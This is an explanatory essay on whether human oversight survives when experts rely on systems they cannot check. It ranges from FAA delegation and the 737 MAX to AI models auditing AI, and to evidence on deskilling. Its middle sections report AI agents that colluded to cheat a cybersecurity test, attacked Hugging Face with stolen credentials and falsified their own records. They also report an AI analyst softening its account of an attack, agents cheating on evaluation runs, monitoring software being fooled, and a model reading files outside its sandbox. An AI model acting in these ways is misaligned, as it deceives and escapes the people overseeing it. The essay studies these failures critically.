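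He began with a test that looks simple. Before the FAA approves a jet engine, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Engines are expensive, so the agency tries to make each test represent the worst possible collision. It has to decide how heavy the birds should be, how many to fire, how fast to fire them and which part of the engine is most vulnerable. The rules set the speed at 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at take-off and landing. Critics objected that aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The FAA replied that a faster bird would make the test easier, because the fan blade would absorb a smaller slice of the bird and suffer less stress at its critical point. The pilots' union doubted that anyone had proved this. The right speed depends on how the blades fracture, which specialists also dispute.

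Such decisions require engineers, materials scientists, statisticians and ornithologists, who often settle for compromises and best guesses. The bird test is one of many that an engine must pass, and the engine is one of many systems on an aircraft. People in the industry widely accept that an aircraft could pass every test and still be unsafe. The regulator therefore needs the judgement of people who know the machine intimately, and Downer argues that FAA staff would lack this knowledge even with unlimited money. *Trust and technology* (2010), the journal version of his paper, calls this barrier "inevitable".

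The FAA's solution is to deputise engineers who work for the manufacturers. These designated engineering representatives usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, and they help build the aircraft they assess. The manufacturer pays and usually nominates them, while the FAA chooses, trains and oversees them. Congress first authorised such deputies in the 1920s. In principle, the deputies handle routine checks, and FAA staff set the standards, design the tests and make the final decision.

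The deputies took on much more as aircraft became more complex. Between 1980 and 1992, their number rose by 330% while the FAA's certification staff grew by 31%. The ratio of deputies to staff went from about 3 to 1 to 11 to 1, and exceeded 30 to 1 in some sections that dealt with the most complex systems. By 1993, according to government auditors whom Downer cites, deputies carried out 90 to 95% of all regulatory activities. An internal FAA review in 1989 had already found that staff delegated practically all the certification of a new flight management system on the Boeing 747-400, because they did not know it well enough to help design the tests or verify the results. The staff had never learned to assess such a system, so this was outpacing rather than forgetting. The agency identified 23 fields in which it needed its own specialists, but at one point it had filled only 8 posts.

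Downer argues that the FAA assesses the people who build aircraft instead of the aircraft, a practice he calls second-order regulation. Very little first-order evaluation, of the aircraft themselves, is left inside the agency. Officials work out which engineers are competent, honest and willing to raise a problem, partly from years of discussing designs with them and partly from gossip. A regulator at Britain's defence ministry described the same practice in a 1996 interview that Downer quotes, saying that within a single organisation some groups were perfectly good at safety-critical work while others could not be relied on to program a fruit machine.

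Judging people in this way still takes some technical knowledge. Downer borrows a distinction by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between the expertise needed to do technical work and the expertise needed to discuss it with those who do. FAA officials have the second kind. They could not design a fan blade, but they can follow an argument about one and tell whose opinion other engineers respect.

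Aircraft certification is the best available example for the rival view. The FAA could not directly check most of what it certified, yet flying did not become dangerous. Investigators identified the causes of 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 and attributed only 12.5% of them to a failure of the aircraft's design or systems.

Trust in engineers may not be the only reason aviation is safe, however, because safety and profit usually go together in the industry. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy the DC-10, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer has argued elsewhere that people can also know how reliable aircraft are from long experience with similar ones in service. He doubts that shared interests always protect the public, since a manufacturer may stake its survival on a new design, and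 an engineer who helped to build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge.

A regulator that relies on a community of experts also inherits their view of the problem. The FAA defined a safe aircraft as one that does not crash, which made it hard to argue for equipment that helps passengers survive a crash, such as smoke hoods and rear-facing seats. Yet by some estimates, fire, smoke or toxic fumes caused about three in four deaths in survivable crashes. Picking trustworthy engineers would not have corrected this omission, because the engineers defined safety the same way.

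### The Boeing 737 MAX

Downer wrote before the arrangement's worst failure. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. During development, the company raised the limit on how far the software could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not fully update the safety documents it gave the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans to certify it were adequate.

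In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published a harsher account. During a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees deputised to act for the FAA knew about the session but did not report it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the deputies who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

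By then the FAA had also weakened the method Downer described, in which the agency relied on knowing whom to trust. From 2009, it authorised Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing selected and managed the individual deputies.

Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors, activate only once each time the nose rose too far, and let pilots override it. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. A month later, Congress passed a law that requires the agency to approve deputies individually and penalises managers who interfere with them. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and bars the agency from delegating findings about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

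The MAX shows that a regime can keep its form and lose much of its function without AI, which supports the rival view's claim that the danger is old. The recovery supports the rival view more strongly. Other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Once investigators had the flight recorders and Boeing's documents, they could explain the fault in terms a newspaper reader could follow, and engineers outside the company could check the repair. The original evaluation had gone wrong mainly because the FAA lacked information, some of which Boeing had withheld. But the repair depended on people outside Boeing who could understand the aircraft themselves. Without them, regulators would have had to take the company's word for the new software too.

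### AI as normal technology

AI regulators are in much the same position as the FAA. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes the relevant expertise as concentrated almost entirely in the companies that need regulating. Regulators can borrow it through staff exchanges, advisory panels and joint research, but von Knebel warns that borrowing may deepen their dependence unless they also build expertise of their own.

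The most influential current version of the rival view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it like a separate species. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be major and unpredictable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that a long chain of causes runs from a more capable AI system to its effects on society. AI causes benefit or harm when somebody deploys it, so companies, professions and governments have many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside the system itself, so it could not escape them by improving its own design.

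On this view, people can keep control of an AI system without understanding everything it does. They can restrict its access, monitor its actions and install cut-offs, much as a bank limits what any one employee can do. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, predicts that most human tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. If so, the World Economic Forum essay's prediction that overseers will lose their skill may be wrong, because controlling AI could give them more practice at judging it.

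Later versions have added qualifications. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but said he was not losing much sleep over it. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called institutions an important source of stability but said they need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. It also reported that expert reviewers had rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. This is some evidence that people can still judge advanced AI's work, although a weak paper is easier to recognise than a hidden fault in a capable system.

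In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes six claims in the original essay, including the claim that control is enough to reduce the risk without alignment (giving AI systems aims that match human intentions). This dispute bears on human competence because external limits also require judgement. An official who can cut off a system's access to a power grid still needs a reliable sign that it is time to do so. If that sign comes only from another AI system, the official must again decide whether to trust an AI assessor.

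### Where it takes an expert to recognise one

The comparison with ordinary experts depends on outsiders having some way to tell good experts from bad ones. In a 2018 paper, *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argued that some fields have no independent test of expertise, so it takes expertise to recognise expertise. Nguyen called these fields cognitive islands. Moral and aesthetic judgement may be examples, but car repair is not, because a customer can see whether the car starts. Novices on an island have to choose advisers using their own poor judgement, so they may choose bad advisers, whose advice makes their judgement worse. This can happen even when they reason carefully and in good faith.

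Non-experts can catch some errors in AI safety assessments. If an assessor reports that a system will never give instructions for making a poison, and a tester then obtains them by rewording the request, anyone can see that the assessor was wrong. A claim that the system has no hidden aims is much harder to test. Suppose an official accepts an AI assessor's word on that claim, then asks the same assessor to recommend other assessors and design the tests for them. Every later check would depend on the first choice, and an error in it could spread through the whole arrangement. Goldman's criteria for judging experts offer only limited protection, because it can take expertise to tell a real rebuttal from a smooth evasion, or to know which past successes are relevant.

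In a 2009 article on computer simulation, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to people who do not know all the steps that matter to its result. It is essentially opaque if creatures like them could never know all those steps. A large climate simulation, for example, makes far more calculations than anyone could follow. He used the phrase "anthropocentric predicament" for the difficulty of understanding and evaluating scientific methods that exceed human abilities. Hardwig's physicists could divide the evidence among 99 people, but adding people would not solve the problem of an essentially opaque process.

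This differs from ordinary expertise, but the difference does not settle the dispute. Scientists already use simulations that they cannot follow step by step. They test these simulations against observations and cases with known answers, just as drug reviewers can judge a medicine without knowing how it works. The same reply applies to Rost's distinction between opaque and incomprehensible reasoning, which raises the same difficulty. However, a climate model cannot recognise that it is being tested, so good test results are stronger evidence about it than about an AI system that might recognise a test.

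Human experts also offer reassurance beyond their knowledge. An aircraft engineer told Downer that everyone on a project knew their own families would fly on the aircraft. A deputy who lies can lose a career or face prosecution. Engineers also have similar training, so they have some idea how a colleague might go wrong, whether through haste, ambition or loyalty to the company. Hardwig allowed laypeople to reject an expert's opinion because of bias or bad faith, which they can often spot because they know what tempts people.

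An AI assessor has no family on the aircraft and cannot go to prison. Holding its maker legally liable would restore part of the incentive to assess carefully, but mainly for harms that somebody eventually traces to the assessor. Personal stakes do not always keep people honest either. Boeing's employees had families, careers and legal duties, and some of them still withheld information from the FAA.

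### The facts in dispute

Both sides accept that nearly everyone must rely on experts they cannot check. They disagree about whether enough people will be able to check the experts, human or artificial, on whom everyone else relies. Much of that disagreement turns on matters of fact:

- whether experts lose skill when AI does their work, or stay in practice by supervising it
- whether people can check systems more capable than themselves, for instance by reproducing a fault they could never have found
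- whether AI assessors make different mistakes from the systems they assess, so that their agreement carries the weight Goldman described
- whether the important results appear early and often enough to give an AI assessor a useful track record
- whether, after a regime has trusted the wrong assessor, anyone is left who can discover the mistake and repair it, as investigators and engineers did with the 737 MAX

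## How far the assessment of AI already relies on AI

AI systems already do much of the work of assessing AI, at least at some of the companies that build it. In one well-documented investigation in the summer of 2026, three people had to work out what roughly 1,200 AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task by themselves over many steps) had done. They managed this only by having an AI model do most of the reading.

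### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents worked together to cheat on a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Along the way they attacked the AI company Hugging Face and falsified small parts of their own records. OpenAI then let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on August 26. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000.

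The main evidence was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning. The agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 novels, which would take 27 years to read at one a day. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits.

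The investigators gave the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that is also sold to the public. In each "sweep", the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as tampering with records or thinking about warning a human. It flagged passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another copy of the model then read the highest-rated passages and a sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The team ran twelve sweeps over the full set. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators ran out of time to read much of the output from some sweeps. They read many of the agents' messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but an analysis agent had usually chosen those parts.

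The assessor was also involved in the attack. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model, which the investigators could not question. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the assessor got wrong

Some of the errors were ordinary sloppiness. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records. A later search designed to find them turned up 96 transcripts with clear evidence of falsification, about 7% of the total, but the investigators knew of several cases that it had also missed.

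A more worrying error occurred in the analysis of an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a bland and false description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the behaviour. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were organising the attack.

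The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They feared that this might have made their report too sympathetic to the agents or too admiring of them. They had no specific evidence that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it lying, and copies of it had joined in activity that those copies knew was unwanted.

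In the case of the stolen credentials, a second reading made the assessment worse. One anecdote is weak evidence of how often that happens, and experiments that measure how many faults AI assessors catch are better. Anyone who knew what "the board" was could see the mistake at once, but a person had to read that page to find it. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes were in the pages that no one read.

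### Where the investigators could check its work

Some of the delegated work was much easier to trust. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and wanted to know whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant ones. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and told an analysis agent to find which agent had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, it could trace only three to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity, and supplied a much larger set. When the investigators ran an improved version of the test on the new set, the analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and linked another six to a particular agent.

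The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team and its analysis agents wrote a program to estimate them. OpenAI looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

AI did most of the work in both examples, but the investigators could check its answers against something it had not produced. They had no such check on whether an agent had meant to deceive anyone. The evidence they had that was independent of the AI came from OpenAI, which had an interest in the findings. OpenAI had also set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their judgement calls.

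### Whether people could have done it alone

The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would not have made most of the model's errors. They also thought a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. According to Albergotti, Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation".

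Albergotti concluded that using AI to counter AI had fallen short in a real-world test. This seems a little harsh, because without the model, three people would have read a tiny part of the record and might never have learned that their early transcripts covered less than a third of the activity. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says he thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The METR team talked to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, which helped them understand how OpenAI had put the data together.

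Whether reading the full set is "infeasible" also depends on the deadline and the size of the team. A hundred people each reading a novel's worth of transcript a day could finish in about 100 days, although they would then have to combine their findings. By comparison, the House committee's report on the 737 MAX came out eighteen months after the second crash. A society could probably arrange for people to read the transcripts from one incident, but not from every incident if incidents became common. The investigators in this case had not lost any skill and could usually recognise a bad analysis when they read one, but they had too much to read. This is an example of outpacing, and it supports the weaker versions of the argument that AI undermines oversight more than the strong one.

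### How AI agents' judgement compares with experts'

The investigators had some warning about their assistant. Earlier in the year, METR had tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. METR mainly wanted to know whether agents inside those companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

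To reach that judgement, METR had to establish what the agents were good at. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or working out what an adversary was doing. METR's August investigators cited this work when they described their analysis agents as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers.

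This weakness is awkward for an AI assessor because its judgments are often hard to test. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but someone reading the record of an agent that may have been hiding what it did often has nothing to run, and has to consider what the agent wanted and what it might have left out. METR tested models from early 2026, and newer ones are more capable, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale after that assessment, still had the problem in August.

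METR also found that agents had cheated in some runs that at first looked successful, so an evaluator who trusts the score without examining the run can overestimate what a model can do.

People also kept an advantage over automated monitors. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. A model might not have been able to do the same. METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

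The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have dropped out without the public hearing about it. METR chose not to make some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

### Claude's part in assessing Claude

Developers routinely use AI to assess their models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks), describes the automated audit that is the company's broadest test of how its Claude models behave. People write about 1,150 scenarios, and an AI model, the investigator, acts them out with the model under test. The investigator can write the tested model's instructions, play the user, invent the results of the tested model's actions, and go back to an earlier point to try something else. A separate judge model scores the behaviour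 on about 30 dimensions, such as honesty. Each tested model goes through 2,300 sessions, far more than a small human team could conduct in the weeks before a release.

The results support some of Anthropic's most prominent safety claims. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on this audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, also opens its alignment summary with the audit, and reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5. These scores depend on which bad behaviour one AI system provoked and another recognised.

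Anthropic also gathers evidence by monitoring how its staff use new models, examining the models' internal workings and bringing in outside testers. One of these testers saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. The September card also has a section on the audit's possible blind spots, and another in which Claude reviews the assessment. As with any expert, Claude's review is more useful when it points out an omission that a person can confirm than when it approves the assessment.

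Anthropic also used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, working under time pressure, according to the model's *System Card*, published in February 2026. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for largely dismissing that risk on the ground that it had found no evidence of danger. The objection has some merit, because a model that had tampered with its tests might leave no such evidence.

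Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model offers a way around this circularity. One of its main claims is that Opus 4.6 could not undermine the alignment assessment, partly because it was not reliable enough at complex tasks. This is a better argument than one that depends on the model's good intentions, but it weakens as models improve. By September, Anthropic was describing Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

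One obvious precaution is to use a different model as the grader. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April, the older Opus 4.6 served as a grader and reviewed transcripts, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, from the same digest. An older model has less reason to hide a newer model's flaws than the newer model has to hide its own, but both may still miss the same problems.

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critique of the February card, claims that most of the card was "Claude evaluating Claude", with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days to test the model. This criticism would be too broad for the September card, which reports human-run evaluations of chemical and biological risks, although Anthropic still ran most of the evaluations itself.

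Research on fixing misaligned models is also coming to rely on AI. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude trained other models, without human direction, to score better on public benchmarks for common failures. This resembles the trial and error on a measurable target that Christiano worried about. Anthropic also said in its August risk report that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into its products and internal systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Some of that code probably runs evaluations.

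People can still reject a developer's conclusions. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), written with access to some non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. A few experts can read and reject a written argument of ordinary length, but they cannot review in the same way the thousands of automated sessions that such arguments increasingly cite.

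All of these documents come from or concern Anthropic, and other developers may rely on AI more or less than it does. OpenAI's researchers told the METR team that they were running their own monitoring systems over the July transcripts to look for severe deception, and had found nothing notable so far.

### What regulators use AI for

Public regulators use AI too, but mostly to sort through information about banks, factories and imports. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a draft study for a US government body that advises federal agencies, gives several examples. The Securities and Exchange Commission has one tool that flags suspicious company filings and another that looks for signs of insider trading. At the Environmental Protection Agency, a trial system for choosing which sites to inspect improved the detection of waste violations by 47%. The Department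 of Agriculture has tried a similar system to find invasive pests at ports.

Officials use these tools to decide where to look, and an inspector who visits a site finds out whether the tool was right about it. But having an official sign off every referral does not catch the cases the tool missed, because the official never sees them. To find them, the agency would also have to inspect some sites at random. The METR investigators had the same problem when an analysis agent chose which passages they read.

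Financial regulators have reported their own use of AI in more detail. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 130 central banks and other authorities, which answered between October 2025 and January 2026, so the numbers have probably risen since. About half were still only exploring AI or not using it at all. For some of the tasks most relevant to oversight, the numbers were as follows:

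| Task | In full use | In pilot | Authorities that do this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching markets for misconduct | 7 | 16 | 74 |
| Supervising controls on money laundering | 8 | 13 | 78 |
| Supervising and inspecting firms | 5 | 21 | 108 |
| Checking whether applicants are fit to run a firm | 7 | 10 | 110 |
| Approving products or services | 0 | 9 | 103 |

Regulators used AI more often for searching large amounts of data than for licensing. The Cambridge researchers suggest this is because licensing criteria are often qualitative, which makes it hard to train a system on them, and because a regulator may have to explain a refusal clearly.

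The researchers hold that AI should not replace regulators' judgement. Contributors from the Inter-American Development Bank describe a division of labour in which machines check and classify data while staff make the judgements and enforcement decisions. This is sensible, but it protects the public only if staff are prepared to disagree with the machines' results, and World Bank contributors list over-reliance on automated outputs among the risks. Regulators seem less worried about this than the firms they supervise, as only 42% of regulators were concerned about loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting", compared with 60% of traditional financial institutions.

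None of the 28 tasks in the survey consists of judging an AI system. Many regulators had not begun to examine AI in the firms they oversee at all. Only 24% collected data on how the industry uses AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026). Most financial regulators have therefore not yet had to decide whether to trust one AI system's assessment of another.

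The economists Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), argue that financial supervisors will need their own AI because periodic reports and inspections are too slow when banks' AI systems react to one another within minutes. They want supervisors to connect their AI directly to the banks' AI to test how the banks' systems respond. They also suggest automatic facilities that could release emergency funds before private AI systems start a run. People would have to use their judgement when setting the conditions for these releases, because nobody would have time to approve each one.

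S&P Global's *Closing the gap* found that only a handful of supervisors were trying out AI agents, on low-risk applications. The Cambridge survey found a higher figure, around 28%, but this includes pilots.

### The same few suppliers

Danielsson and Uthemann think most authorities would find it close to impossible to build their own AI models, since a good private system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of regulators had built internal workflows on outside companies' models. OpenAI was the most common supplier, used by 48% of regulators and 76% of financial firms. Twenty-four percent of regulators used no large general-purpose model.

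A supervisor and the bank it supervises will therefore often be customers of the same AI company. The figures don't show that OpenAI's models are judging banks, because they also include routine uses such as drafting and summarising. But if supervisors later use AI to examine the banks' AI, many may start with a model from the same supplier, as the METR investigators did. A price rise or an outage at that supplier would also affect supervisors and banks at the same time.

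Concentration among suppliers was named as a concern by 43% of regulators, compared with 28% of firms. Danielsson and Uthemann write that authorities are reluctant to send confidential data to a commercial system, especially one in another country. They suggest that authorities work with suppliers in their own jurisdiction, over which they have control. However, few countries have a leading AI developer, so many regulators would have to choose between a weaker domestic model and a stronger one that they do not control.

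## Whether experts lose skill when AI does the work

The METR investigators had an AI model do most of their reading and could still usually recognise a bad analysis. It is less clear whether people would keep that ability after ten years of working this way, or whether newcomers would ever acquire it. Engineers had the same worry decades ago, when computers took over the controls in chemical plants and power stations.

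### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both jobs are harder than they look.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may now overshoot like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the job then requires more skill than on an ordinary day.

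The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault also fades. People recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once operated plants manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

Monitoring is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Some managers made operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that a company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.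 Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

Her paper covers three problems that later researchers have had to separate. Experienced people may lose their skill, newcomers may never develop it, and people who are still skilled may stop checking the machine's work because it is nearly always right.

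Experts can lose skills to automation even when it involves no AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI can erode experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

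Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

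This was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a busier clinic or a different mix of patients could still explain some of it. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination did not change.

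On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before they had it. This result is hard to interpret. The doctors' skill may have declined so much that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

Even if the fall was real, it may not have been a loss of skill in Bainbridge's sense. Someone with 27 years' experience would probably not forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cited an earlier mammogram experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. A change in attention could reverse quickly once the software was gone.

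A Norwegian trial tested roughly that. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. This time the researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

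| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate without AI changed significantly between the first phase and the last. This is reassuring, but the study was too small to be conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the study does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were also an average of 17 months further into their careers by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a decline.

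Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the two studies disagree because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the software is removed. A Japanese study makes this explanation for the disagreement less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) reported on a hospital that installed the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection did not decline in the rooms without it, even though the hospital was using AI in the other rooms throughout. The study covered 4,712 matched patients but only one hospital, and the doctors' three additional years of experience could again have hidden a loss of skill.

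The Polish result is therefore a warning, but nobody has yet reproduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in that study. Patients may still benefit from the software. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reported on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, in which doctors at every skill level detected more adenomas while using AI. But how well someone can check the tool depends on how well they see without it.

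### Learning with an assistant

The evidence about newcomers is better, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. The trial most relevant to oversight is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), conducted at Anthropic. The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several jobs at once, which none had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

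The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. That is a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives it as 17%, and Anthropic's own summary reports averages of 50% and 67%. The effect was fairly large, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group also did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

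The gap was widest on debugging, or finding what is wrong with a piece of code, which is the skill someone would need to supervise AI-written software. According to Shen and Tamkin, the programmers without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four programmers who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own mistakes, averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the seven may simply have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the two tasks, for which people had at most 35 minutes, so it did not test how skill changes over a career.

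In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and watch screen recordings to get a clean comparison. Any agency that wants to know what its staff can do without AI may have similar trouble.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three larger experiments on 1,222 people recruited online. In each of them, some participants had an AI assistant that supplied answers on request and then disappeared without warning. The last three problems measured what they could do alone:

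| Experiment | Solved alone after AI help | Solved by those who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

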